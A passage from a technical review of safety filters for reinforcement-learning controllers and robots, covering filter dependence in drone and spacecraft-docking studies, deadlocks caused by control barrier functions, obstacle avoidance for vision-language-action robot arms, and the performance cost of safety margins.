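The filter also made training much safer. The ordinary agents broke a limit in 82.8% of training steps, and the filtered agents in 0.22%. The ordinary agents' rate was so high partly because the drone kept flying after it broke a limit. The experiment allowed this because ending the run at that point had prevented those agents from learning the task. The figure of eight also extended beyond the position limits, so an agent that was not penalized for crossing them had an incentive to do so.

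With the filter on, the filtered agents' final return was 214.1, 7% higher than the ordinary agents' 200.2. When the researchers gave the ordinary agents a penalty of 0.1 for each step that broke a limit, their return rose to 210.3, which cut the lead to about 2%. That is well within the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence of better performance. The penalised agents still broke a limit in 67% of training steps, which would rule out that kind of training on a real drone.

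Some of the faster learning also came from safe starting positions, which clearly improved both learning speed and final return. Hamilton and colleagues had criticised earlier studies for giving only the safe agents easier starting positions, and the drone study's main comparison has the same imbalance. However, the drone study also tested each measure separately, which shows the effect of the starting positions. Using all three measures together gave the best results.

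The researchers then tested controllers trained in the detailed simulator on a real drone. Each controller made five flights, in which the drone had to fly a figure of eight twice in 15 seconds, for a maximum return of 375. The ordinary controller averaged 263.5, and the best filter-trained one averaged 316.1, or 20% more. A controller trained without the filter but penalized for violations averaged 311.7, so the penalty alone achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement. This controller also flew more smoothly than the best filter-trained one.

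### When an agent comes to depend on its filter

If overrides don't reduce its reward, an agent has no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions. A cart that holds the throttle open and relies on the filter to brake will receive as much reward as a cart that brakes for itself. The agent then performs well only while the filter is on.

The drone study shows how the size of the correction penalty changes this. The table's last column measures how sharply commands changed with the filter on, so lower numbers mean smoother flight.

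| How the agent trained | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Change in commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

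Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered the return by only 1.6% with the filter on, raised it from 31.2 to 210.7 with the filter off, and halved the chattering. A weight of 100 made the drone too cautious. Even at a weight of 10, the return with the filter off varied by 50 points, so some flights still went badly. All the agents sometimes broke the limits with the filter off, so an agent that can do its task without the filter may still need it to stay safe.

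Hamilton and colleagues ran a larger study of agents' dependence on the filter. They trained 880 agents, ten in each of 88 set-ups, and tested every trained agent 100 times with the filter on and off. They criticized the unfair comparisons that had inflated earlier results, and also objected that many studies reported only one training run, which lets researchers pick a lucky one.

In the docking tasks, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. The table gives success rates for agents trained with PPO. All the filters in the table switched to a backup controller at the last moment. Some decided when to switch by simulating the backup controller, and others used a formula for the safe set.

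| Task | Filter in training | Penalty | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | Simulated backup | None | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Simulated backup | For overrides | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | Simulated backup | None | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Simulated backup | For overrides | 89% | 92% |
| 2D docking | Safe-set formula | None | 85% | 83% |
| 2D docking | Safe-set formula | For overrides | 88% | 89% |
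| 2D docking | None | For speeding | 67% | 68% |

Agents depended on the filter most in 2D docking, where success fell from 92% to 34% without it. A penalty for overrides reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. In 3D docking, agents trained with the same kind of filter and a penalty did not need the filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence, and that chance differences between training runs affect whether it develops. They used only one small penalty, which may explain why it worked less reliably than the larger penalty weights used for the drone. They left the effect of penalty size for later work.

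Agents can also have a high success rate and still depend on the filter for safety. Those trained with the safe-set formula and no penalty docked almost as often when the filter was off, but they broke a speed limit on about 155 steps per run. Agents trained with a penalty for overrides broke it on about one step per run. Their runs also lasted about 700 steps instead of 230, as one would expect of a spacecraft that keeps to the limit.

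Hamilton and colleagues judged agents mainly by their performance with the filter off. By that standard, agents trained with a penalty and no filter were the most consistent across the study. When training itself has to be safe, the researchers recommend a filter with a penalty for overrides, and in many of the PPO tests this combination did better than the penalty alone. In 2D docking with the safe-set formula, for example, agents trained this way succeeded 89% of the time without the filter, compared with 68% for agents trained with only a penalty. The study's evidence for penalties is therefore stronger than its evidence against filters.

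### Removing the shield

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, May 2026) tested what happens when the shield is removed. The researchers trained agents to keep several simulated machines balanced while sending as few commands as possible. With each command, the agent also chose how long to wait before sending the next one. If the shield predicted that a machine would tilt too far, a simple backup controller took over and the agent lost 100 points.

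The researchers then removed both the override and its penalty and retrained the agents. The new agents sent commands more often but controlled the machines less well. The average time between commands fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a drone that moved in two dimensions. The measure of how far the machine strayed from its target position doubled for the cart and tripled for the drone.

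Most of this difference probably arose during training. In one set of cart tests, the shield overrode only 0.04% of the trained agent's actions, too few to explain such a large gap. But removing the shield took away both its protection and the penalty that served as a warning signal, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The drone and docking studies suggest that the penalty may account for much of the difference.

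The result was also less clear on a more realistic drone that moved in three dimensions. Without the shield, the agent waited slightly longer between commands (0.310 seconds, versus 0.302 with it), but the drone tilted about twice as much. The finished agent never triggered the shield in these tests, so any benefit from the shield must have come during training.

Haroon and colleagues also replaced the shield with an adjustable Lagrangian penalty. On the three simpler machines, the penalized agents waited 21–52% less between commands than the shielded agents and broke the hard limit on up to 35% of steps. On the more realistic drone, they waited slightly longer than the shielded agent and never broke the limit. The drone agents used a different learning algorithm from those on the simpler machines, which may explain part of the difference.

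The studies also conflict on which algorithms benefit from enforcing safety during training. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that on-policy methods such as PPO gain more from a filter than off-policy ones such as SAC, but their SAC agents almost never docked, with or without a filter, and the task's rewards had been designed for PPO. Haroon and colleagues could not get PPO to work on their pendulum, while off-policy methods did well. Neither study is a good basis for a general rule.

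### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the filter stays on during the final test. In the drone study, the best filtered agent did slightly better than the best penalised agent with the filter on, and far worse with it off. Testing with the filter on is enough if the filter will always be running when the machine is used, but testing with it off also matters if the filter might fail or the machine's computer is too small to run it.

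How the unfiltered agent's training handles violations matters just as much. An agent that receives a suitable penalty for violations learns many of the same lessons as a filtered one. Without a penalty, it learns habits that a filter will later interrupt, which makes training with the filter look better. Ending the run after a violation can act as a penalty, as it probably did in Oh and colleagues' Safety Gymnasium tests, but it also cuts short the agent's experience and can stop it from learning at all.

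The effect on learning also depends on the task. When the best behaviour is well inside the safe set, as in balancing a pendulum, a filter mostly blocks useless actions, and a penalty for corrections pushes the agent toward that behaviour. When the best route runs along the edge of the safe set, the filter intervenes more often, aliasing affects the actions that matter most, and a penalty may keep the agent too far from the edge.

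### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would train agents in four ways: with neither a filter nor a penalty, with a penalty for violations, with a filter alone, and with a filter and a penalty for its corrections. All agents would start from the same safe positions, and researchers would put equal effort into tuning each method. They would test each method on two versions of the same task, one with the best route well inside the safe set and one with the best route along its edge. They would train the unfiltered agents both with runs that end at a violation and with runs that continue past it.

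The researchers would test every finished agent with the filter on and off, over at least ten training runs and with both on-policy and off-policy algorithms. They would separately report steps, computing time and violations during training, and include the time needed to build the filter. No study described here does all of this.

If the filtered agents still learned in fewer steps than the well-tuned penalised agents in both versions of the task, that would suggest that constraints help. If they fell behind only when the best route ran along the edge, whether filtering slows learning would depend on the task. If the penalised agents matched them in both versions and also did better with the filter off, the main reason to filter during training would be to prevent damage while the agent learns. For final performance, existing results are closest to this last outcome, but they also suggest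 that a filter can reduce the number of steps an agent needs to learn.

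## Does correcting one action at a time spoil a good plan?

Most barrier filters choose the closest permitted action at each step without looking ahead. Gros and colleagues showed that this action may not be the best safe one even for a single step. Over a whole task, many small corrections can add up to more than one early correction would have, and they can stop the robot permanently. The problem mainly affects filters added to a finished controller, because a controller trained with its filter can learn to avoid needless corrections.

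### Corrections that add up

Suppose the cart has a speed limit of 3 m/s and is moving at 2.5 m/s. Its controller acts ten times a second and always proposes full throttle, 2 m/s². Three filters could enforce the limit:

- A *switching filter* brakes at 2 m/s² whenever another step of full throttle would break the limit.
- A *one-step filter* makes the smallest sufficient change at each step.
- A *planning filter* chooses all ten commands for the next second together, so that the sum of the squared changes is as small as possible.

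| Filter | Commands over one second, in m/s² | Total squared correction | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 2, 2, then −2 and 2 alternately | 64 | 2.78 m |
| One-step | 2, 2, 1, then 0 | 29 | 2.94 m |
| Planning | 0.5 throughout | 22.5 | 2.75 m |

The switching filter makes the cart chatter between throttle and braking. Each burst of braking leaves just enough room for one more burst of throttle, which takes the cart back to the limit. The planning filter avoids this because its plan accounts for the corrections that full throttle now would require later.

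The planning filter makes the smallest total correction, but the cart covers the least distance with it. Smaller corrections to the controller's commands therefore do not always improve task performance.

### Estimating the corrections still to come

Planning many steps ahead takes computing time. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, avoid most of it by training a neural network in advance. For each state, the network estimates W, the total squared correction that the filter will still have to make. When the filter considers an action u, it calculates

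r = W(next state) − W(current state) + ‖u − u_nom‖².

If W is exact, the best action gives r = 0, because future corrections fall by exactly the size of the current correction. A wasteful action gives a positive r, which the filter penalises. The barrier condition remains a hard constraint, so a poorly trained network may cause clumsy flying but can't cause a collision, as long as the model of the drone is right.

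The researchers simulated a drone that had to fly past two spherical obstacles to reach a goal. They tested each filter from the same 100 starting states, none of which they had used in training.

| Filter | Mean total correction | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Filter with learned W | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Filter planning 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

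In one flight, the controller's first command was safe, so the ordinary filter did not change it. The filter with the learned W changed it at a cost of 0.72, and the total cost of the flight fell from 218.0 to 93.6. The drone also passed the obstacles with at least 22 cm to spare, compared with 6 cm under the ordinary filter.

The largest single correction in that flight was 14.0 with the ordinary filter, 10.6 with the learned W and 6.2 with the 15-step plan. This is indirect evidence that a longer horizon reduces chattering, because a command can still alternate quickly between small values.

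The drone reached the goal safely in every flight with every filter, so halving the correction did not make it more successful. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the experiment does not show how well the learned W would work in a new layout.

The curvature-weighted filter that Lin and Xu designed improves only the choice of action at a single step. In their simulation, a drone followed its path more closely near obstacles than with an ordinary filter, and the calculation took about as long. They plot the gain but don't report an average. The gain also depends on how well the program has learned the value function, because errors in the estimated curvature add to the possible loss. Autenrieb and colleagues note that this filter leaves every safe command unchanged. It therefore can't make a small correction early to avoid a large one later.

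### A robot that stops at a wall

A filter can also prevent a robot from ever finishing its task. Suppose a robot on a flat floor moves at whatever velocity its controller commands, so x′ = u. The controller steers it straight toward the origin with u = −x. A thin wall, 6 m wide, blocks the way. Its near face lies along the line x₁ = 4. The robot's sideways position y is measured from the middle of the wall, so one end is at y = 3.

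With h = x₁ − 4, the barrier condition is u₁ ≥ −k(x₁ − 4). When the robot touches the wall, this becomes u₁ ≥ 0:

1. At the point (4, y), the controller proposes the velocity (−4, −y).
2. The closest permitted velocity is (0, −y), so the filter removes the forward part and keeps the sideways part.
3. The robot slides along the wall with y′ = −y, which means that y shrinks in proportion to e^(−t).
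4. At (4, 0) the controller proposes (−4, 0), the filter removes all of it, and the robot stops.

A robot that reaches the wall 2 m from the middle is 74 cm from the middle after one second and 10 cm after three. It slides away from the nearer end of the wall, which was only 1 m away and where it could have gone round. The robot is deadlocked, and a small push does not free it. If someone moves it 50 cm sideways, the controller proposes a velocity of 0.5 m/s back towards the middle.

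The outcome is different with a round obstacle. Suppose it has a radius of 1 m and its centre is at (3, 0), so the point facing the robot is again (4, 0). If the robot touches the obstacle at an angle θ round from that point, removing the inward part of its velocity leaves it sliding along the surface, away from (4, 0), at a speed of 3 sin θ. The robot still stops if θ is exactly zero. But if the robot is 1 mm to one side, it slides to the side of the obstacle in about 2.5 seconds and goes on to the origin. Small errors in a real robot's sensors and motors would usually free it.

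### When filters create stopping points

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved that such traps can occur even for the simple robot x′ = u and a single convex obstacle. They studied a controller that combines a barrier function h with a *control Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. Safety is a hard constraint and decreasing V is a soft one, so when the two conflict, the controller maintains safety even if V stops decreasing.

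At a stopping point on an obstacle, the slopes of the two functions line up, so ∇V = c∇h for some number c. Whether the point traps the robot depends on how sharply the functions curve. Along the surface, the point is a trap if

V″ − c·h″ > 0,

where the double primes are second derivatives in the sideways direction. For the robot above, V = ½‖x‖² and V″ = 1. The wall is flat, so h″ = 0 and the result is 1, which means a trap. For the round obstacle, h = ½‖x − centre‖² − ½ gives h″ = 1 and c = 4, so the result is −3. These numbers match the calculations by hand. Small sideways displacements shrink at a rate of 1 per second at the wall and grow at a rate of 3 per second on the round obstacle.

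A round obstacle can also trap a robot if the controller corrects sideways errors strongly enough. In the researchers' simulation, V″ was 6 in the sideways direction and c was 3, so the test gives 3. Even a robot that started well away from the obstacle got stuck on it. Reis and colleagues removed the trap by letting the controller rotate V as the robot approached, so that the slopes of V and h never lined up. All the simulated robots then reached the goal from the same starting points.

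In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied filters added to any controller that would reach its goal from any starting point if nothing interfered. They proved that the filter can create stopping points only on the edge of the safe set, where it exactly cancels the system's motion. For a given safe set, the locations of these points do not depend on the choice of h or on how fast the filter lets h fall. With a more permissive k, the robot would therefore reach the wall sooner but still stop at (4, 0).

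They also counted the stopping points for a system with two state variables and one bounded obstacle. Leaving aside borderline cases, the number is always odd, with one more unstable point than stable ones. There is therefore always at least one stopping point, and the best case is a single unstable one, as on the round obstacle. The 6 m wall, with its corners slightly rounded, has three: the trap in the middle and an unstable point at each end. If the safe set is bounded, like the inside of a room, the number is even and can be zero.

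A filtered system can also keep moving without ever reaching its target. Mestres and colleagues give a three-dimensional example in which the system circles forever on the surface of a spherical obstacle, whatever h and α the designer uses. With two state variables, a filter that lets h fall fast enough rules out such cycles. Other systems can drift away without limit. For any linear system with fewer controls than state variables, there is a safe set in which this happens from certain starting points under every controller that keeps the system safe. A better filter would not prevent this drift, because the constraint itself causes it.

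### Tuning the controller and the filter together

Changing the nominal controller can free the robot at the wall. Suppose the controller commands u = (−x₁, x₁ − y), which still leads to the origin when nothing is in the way. At the wall, the sideways velocity is now 4 − y, so the robot slides towards y = 4. Starting from the middle, it passes the end of the wall after 1.4 seconds. One stopping point remains at the opposite corner, but it is unstable.

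*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* automates the search for such changes. A program simulates the filtered robot from hundreds of starting points. To bring the robot closer to the goal, it adjusts the controller's settings, the rate at which h may fall, and the weights the filter uses to measure how close its action is to the controller's. Every controller the program tries must still work without the filter.

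The program removed every stable stopping point in three simulated layouts. In a round room, tuning removed both of the original design's stopping points, one stable and one unstable. With a single round obstacle, tuning removed the stable point and left what appeared to be one unstable point, the minimum possible. In a room with five elliptical obstacles, the original design had three stable points, but after tuning the robot reached the goal from every starting point tested.

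All three tests used the two-dimensional robot x′ = u, so they provide little evidence about more complicated machines. Mestres and colleagues also give an obstacle shape that traps the system under every stabilising controller, so tuning cannot always prevent trapping.

### Robot arms among obstacles

Robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models offer a more realistic test. In December 2025, *VLSA* introduced the SafeLIBERO benchmark and the AEGIS filter. The benchmark has 16 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, each with an obstacle either near the target or in the arm's path. The tasks fall into four groups: Spatial, Goal, Object and Long, whose tasks have several stages. Each method gets 1,600 attempts.

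AEGIS works on one action at a time. A vision-language model identifies the most dangerous object in the scene, and depth cameras locate it. AEGIS then fits an ellipsoid around the object and another around the robot's gripper, and a barrier filter keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) correct a whole plan instead. The model they used, π0.5, produces ten actions at once by starting from random numbers and refining them in ten rounds, a method called *flow matching*. After each round, their program predicts where the gripper would go. If the path breaks the barrier condition, the program finds the smallest change to the ten actions that would satisfy it. The model then refines the corrected plan, so it can adapt the remaining actions to the detour.

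Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, keep a filter like AEGIS but add detours around obstacles. When an obstacle blocks the planned path, their program compares a route to the left with one to the right. Each route has three waypoints, for entering the detour, leaving it and rejoining the original path. The filter then looks for a safe action that is close to the model's proposal and heads for the next waypoint.

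A waypoint can fail if the filter gives it too little weight. Suppose the robot at the wall gets a waypoint at y = 4, 1 m beyond the end of the wall, and its controller is again u = −x. If the filter weights the waypoint and the original command equally, the sideways velocity is 2 − y, and the robot stops at y = 2. It passes the end of the wall only if the filter gives the waypoint more than three times the weight of the original command.

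The table gives the results on SafeLIBERO, all with π0.5 as the underlying model. In the first three rows, the method could change only the gripper's position, not its angle.

| Source | Safety layer | Runs without a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VLSA*, position only | None | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| *VLSA*, position only | AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| English and colleagues, position only | Constrained flow matching | 82.8% | 81.6% |
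| *VLSA*, full movement | None | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| *VLSA*, full movement | AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues | AEGIS | 64.7% | 62.8% |
| Park and colleagues | Route-guided repair | 69.1% | 65.0% |

### Why safety and success can rise together

AEGIS raised task success by 10 to 17 percentage points even though it only blocked collisions. A collision does not end a run in this benchmark, but the arm may get stuck against the obstacle or knock it over so that it hides the target. The subset argument still holds, since the model could have avoided the obstacles by itself but had not learned to, because objects rarely got in the arm's way in the original version of the benchmark.

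This may also explain why AEGIS lowered task success in the *SafeDojo* comparison. The starting model there already avoided most collisions, so the filter had fewer failures to prevent and the harm from its interruptions mattered more. Differences in how the two teams set up the filter may have contributed too.

The main evidence for correcting whole plans comes from the Long tasks, where English and colleagues' method succeeded in 76.8% of runs, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS and 35.8% with no safety layer. The comparison is not entirely fair, because their method took the obstacles' positions directly from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras. However, the two methods avoided collisions about equally often on these tasks (82.5% and 79.6%), so better information about obstacles is unlikely to explain most of the gap in success.

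Extra time may explain more of it. *VLSA* stopped each Object run after 300 steps, but English and colleagues' Object runs averaged 306, so their limit must have been higher. They may have allowed more time on the Long tasks too.

The evidence for route guidance is weaker. Park and colleagues ran AEGIS themselves under the same conditions, which makes the comparison fairer, but they made only ten attempts at each task. Their method finished without a collision in 49.7% of runs, compared with 47.2% for AEGIS. These percentages correspond to 320 runs per method, a difference of eight runs. Their method had a higher rate of collision-free success than AEGIS on the Object tasks (55.0% compared with 41.3%) but a lower rate on the Goal tasks (67.5% compared with 73.8%). They did not test the model without a filter.

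### What local avoidance misses

A filter that only prevents the next collision does not help the arm return to its task. In *VLSA*'s tests with full movement, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free runs on the Long tasks from 16.5% to 59.8%, but task success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as high above the table. The model then behaved erratically and did not recover. A task with several stages may take the arm past the same obstacle repeatedly, so the filter has more chances to push it into such positions.

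AEGIS also locates the obstacle only once, at the start of a run. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared a filter of this kind with one that tracks every object continuously. The fixed filter received the correct starting positions from the simulator. The tracking filter has to identify the object the arm is meant to touch, or it would block the task. It does this using activity in a small part of π0.5's network, which shows which object the arm is reaching for. The table averages the results over the four groups of tasks.

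| Obstacles | Filter | Runs without a collision | Task success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | None | 17.7% | 56.4% | 15.8% |
| Still | Fixed | 79.2% | 70.4% | 59.4% |
| Still | Tracking | 72.6% | 69.3% | 56.8% |
| Moving | None | 23.8% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Moving | Fixed | 29.3% | 63.5% | 25.5% |
| Moving | Tracking | 73.1% | 69.1% | 55.8% |

When the obstacles moved, the tracking filter left overall task success almost unchanged but more than doubled the share of runs that succeeded without a collision. The fixed filter gave little protection and lowered task success, because it kept steering the arm away from places the obstacles had already left.

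Tracking did not solve the problem with long tasks. With moving obstacles, task success on the Long group fell from 63.5% without a filter to 45.5% with the tracking filter, although collision-free success rose from 18.0% to 34.5%. Some collisions remain because all of these filters protect only the gripper, so the arm's elbow can still hit something.

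## How much performance do safety margins cost?

Oh and colleagues' theorem that filtering need not lower the best safe return applies only to a perfect filter. A real filter has an approximate model and imperfect sensors, so it has to stop the system short of the true limit, by a distance called the safety margin.

If the cart's brakes deliver 2 m/s² but its engineers can guarantee only 1 m/s², its permitted speed at 4 m from the wall falls from 4 to 2.83 m/s, the same drop as with the weak backup controller. Errors in measuring distance also lower the permitted speed. If the sensor may overstate the distance by half a metre, the filter has to treat a reading of 4 m as 3.5 m.

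| Guaranteed braking | Possible error in distance | Permitted speed at a reading of 4 m | Permitted speed at a reading of 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | None | 4 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 1.8 m/s² | None | 3.79 m/s | 1.90 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 0.5 m | 3.74 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | None | 2.83 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 0.5 m | 2.65 m/s | 1 m/s |

Halving the guaranteed braking lowers the permitted speed by 29% at every distance. The sensor error makes little difference at 4 m but a large one at 1 m.

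A safety margin lengthens a journey more when the cart spends more of the journey near its limit. Suppose the cart starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s² and has a top speed of 4 m/s. On a 100 m track, planning for only half the braking increases the journey time from 27 seconds to 28, or by 4%. On a 10 m track, the time increases from 4.5 seconds to 5.5, or by 22%. A car that keeps a following distance in heavy traffic is near its limit for most of the trip.

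### How filters create a margin

A *robust control barrier function* allows for the worst disturbance within a stated size. Suppose the cart's real acceleration is u + w, where w is an unknown error of up to 1 m/s² in either direction. The filter requires

∇h·(f + gu) − (the fastest fall in h that w can cause) ≥ −α(h).

The disturbance reduces the guaranteed braking from 2 to 1 m/s², so the clearance after an emergency stop becomes h = d − v²/2. With α(h) = kh, the condition becomes u ≤ −2 + kh/v. At a distance of 4 m and a speed of 2 m/s, with k = 1 per second, the cart must brake at 1 m/s² or more. The ordinary filter with the same k would let it accelerate at up to 1 m/s². The robust filter makes the cart brake even when there is no disturbance, because it cannot detect whether one is present.

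Errors in the estimated state need a similar allowance. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) adds a second optimisation to the filter. It finds the worst motion the machine could have without control input, given the uncertainty, and the filter then searches for an action that is safe even in that case.

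Model predictive control can build the margin into its plan by giving the optimiser tighter limits than the real ones. These limits usually get tighter for later steps because prediction errors accumulate. If each step can add 5 cm of error, a 20-step plan needs a margin of 1 m at the end. If the controller also corrects half of the existing error at every step, the total stays below 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 cm, so good feedback allows a much smaller margin against the same disturbance.

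Learned filters also need margins for their own errors. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi et al., 2025) trains a network to judge whether an action is safe in a given state without predicting the next state. One reason for this design is that errors compound when a filter learns a model first and then a safety test. The paper tightens the constraint to cover the network's error and proves that the original limits hold as long as that error stays within a known bound.

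### Learning how large the disturbance is

Engineers with little data have to assume a large disturbance. If measurements show that the cart's acceleration error never exceeds 0.2 m/s², the guaranteed braking rises from 1 to 1.8 m/s². The permitted speed at 4 m is then only 5% below the ideal.

*Neural Barriers* (2026) trains a network to estimate the disturbance while the controller is running. In its simulations, the controller stayed safe and became less cautious than a fixed robust filter as it gathered more data. A competing adaptive method broke the safety limit when the researchers made it less cautious. The formal guarantee for the network-based controller holds with a chosen probability and requires a confidence interval around the network's estimate, and adding that interval made the controller more cautious again.

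Rober and colleagues also trained a faster version of their filter for state errors. On a simulated robot with inertia and a drone with 12 state variables, it was about as safe as the worst-case version and less cautious. The other robust filters tested either allowed collisions or were too cautious. The evidence that the trained version is safe comes from these tests, which offer less assurance than a worst-case proof would.

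A designer can also stop planning for the worst case. The filter in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) needs only the disturbance's *quantiles*, such as the strength that 99% of gusts stay below, and can estimate them from data. Suppose the cart's brakes deliver at least 1 m/s² in every stop and at least 1.6 m/s² in 99% of stops. Planning for 1.6 m/s² lets the cart travel at 3.58 m/s instead of 2.83 m/s when it is 4 m from the wall, but the cart may hit the wall in up to 1% of stops from that speed.

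### Allowing a small risk

The second delivery-drone demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, which included wind, shows how such a choice affects learning. Each grid cell had its own wind direction and a 5% chance that the wind would push the drone that way. The researchers compared an unshielded agent with agents whose shields looked 20 steps ahead and used risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

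| Shield | Route the agent learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest, through a narrow gap close to the buildings | Most crashes in training |
| Threshold 0.03 or 0.05 | Between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls | Fastest learning and highest reward |
| Threshold 0 | Longest, all the way round a building | Fewest crashes in training |

The agents allowed to take a small risk earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent allowed no risk. The shield that allowed no risk treated any possible gust as certain, which ruled out the route between the buildings. The unshielded agent was free to take that route but earned less because it did not learn to do so in 400,000 steps.

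The threshold doesn't cap the risk of a whole delivery, because the shield judges each step separately and doesn't count risks the drone has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an action that fails 10% of the time, with a threshold of 0.1 over four steps. The shield allows the action every time, since the agent could always behave safely afterwards. An agent that takes it four times in a row fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A stricter rule could count past risks, but they note that such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

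The shield in this grid world has the exact wind probabilities, so the long detour came from the zero-risk rule and not from a poor model. But the size of the loss depends on the map and on how the reward weighs a crash against a delay. On a map with wide gaps between buildings, the zero-risk route might be no longer than the others. A real drone doesn't have exact wind probabilities, so it would also need a margin for errors in its estimates.

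### How close practical filters come to a perfect one

For a machine with few state variables, researchers can calculate the largest safe set and compare it with the set that a practical filter allows. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a network that estimates the smallest clearance a machine can maintain against the worst disturbance. If the estimate is too low, the filter blocks some safe actions, but if it is too high, the filter may allow a collision. Standard training penalises both errors equally, whereas ConDR pushes the estimates down by a margin ε to make the filter more cautious.

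Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution to their cautious version of the problem satisfies

V_true − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V_true,

where V is the clearance and τ is the time left in the prediction. If ε is 0.1 m/s and the prediction covers one second, the filter underestimates the clearance by at most 10 cm. In return, it can tolerate an error of up to ε in how fast the model predicts the clearance will change. In two simulated problems about avoiding collisions between aircraft, a larger ε let the filter tolerate larger model errors, and its accuracy fell in proportion.

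Across four simulated systems, including a drone with 13 state variables, ConDR had fewer collisions than two similar methods and intervened only slightly more often. This suggests that a well-placed margin can reduce collisions with little loss of performance. But the proof covers the exact solution, which a trained network only approximates, and testing a finite number of states can only estimate the network's worst error.

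Robots that work from camera images may have to refuse safe actions because they can't always distinguish them from unsafe ones. Their networks compress each image into a short list of numbers, and a safe situation and a dangerous one can end up with nearly the same numbers. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) quantifies this problem by sorting recorded actions into groups with similar compressed images and similar commands. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that fall into a group with at least one unsafe action. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions do, the overlap is 20%. A safety filter that makes one decision per group must refuse those 200 to block every unsafe action in the data.

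One study compared three filters on a simulated navigation task, with the same small limit on each filter's probability of accepting an unsafe action. The first used the robot's existing image network, the second used a network trained for both planning and safety, and the third used a separate network trained only to recognise danger. The separate network had the least overlap between safe and unsafe actions. Its filter also refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. Because all three filters had the same safety requirement, the differences in performance came from how well each could tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

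These measures don't show how much the margin reduces return. A filter might block 30% of safe actions without lowering performance, if no good controller would use them, or it might block only 1% and rule out the best route. The filter-inactive set that Kim and colleagues use to compare backup-based filters has the same limitation.

A direct test would use a machine simple enough for its perfect filter to be calculated exactly, such as the aircraft in the three-variable problem that Givens and colleagues studied. Researchers would train one agent with the perfect filter and others with practical filters. The difference in their returns would show how much return is lost to the margin, separate from any lost to the safety limit itself. Researchers would then add known errors to the model and sensors, some within the size the filters assume and some beyond it. If the practical filters lost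 only a few per cent of return and stayed safe under the errors they assume, the no-cost theorem would be a good guide to real machines of that size. Larger machines would need separate tests, since nobody can calculate their perfect filters.

### Performance when conditions change

A safety margin can raise performance when conditions are worse than the model predicts, as it did for the cart whose brakes were weaker than modeled. Tests in ideal conditions measure the delay a margin causes but not the crashes it would prevent in worse conditions.

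Training with constraints can also make a policy more robust. *CBF-RL* (2025) trained simulated robots to reach a goal among obstacles, using a barrier filter, a reward for safe behaviour, both, or neither. When the researchers disturbed the robots' dynamics, the policy trained with both was affected least. That policy could also reach the goal without the filter, while the policy trained with only the filter did much worse without it.

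*V-OCBF* (2025) tested learned barrier functions on a simulated ground vehicle by adding random noise of up to 20% of the control range to each safe action. The safety rate fell only slightly across 500 trials at each noise level, repeated with five random seeds. The noise averaged zero, so errors in one direction tended to cancel errors in the other. The test does not show how the method would handle a constant error, such as worn brakes that are always too weak.

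A filter with a poor model can make a machine less safe than no filter. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a cart that balances a pole and must keep its position and the pole's angle within limits. They added noise to the controller's commands and compared a standard predictive filter with one trained by reinforcement learning. The standard filter used a linear approximation of the cart's motion, which is accurate only when the pole is nearly upright. The table shows the share of steps in which the cart or pole exceeded a limit.

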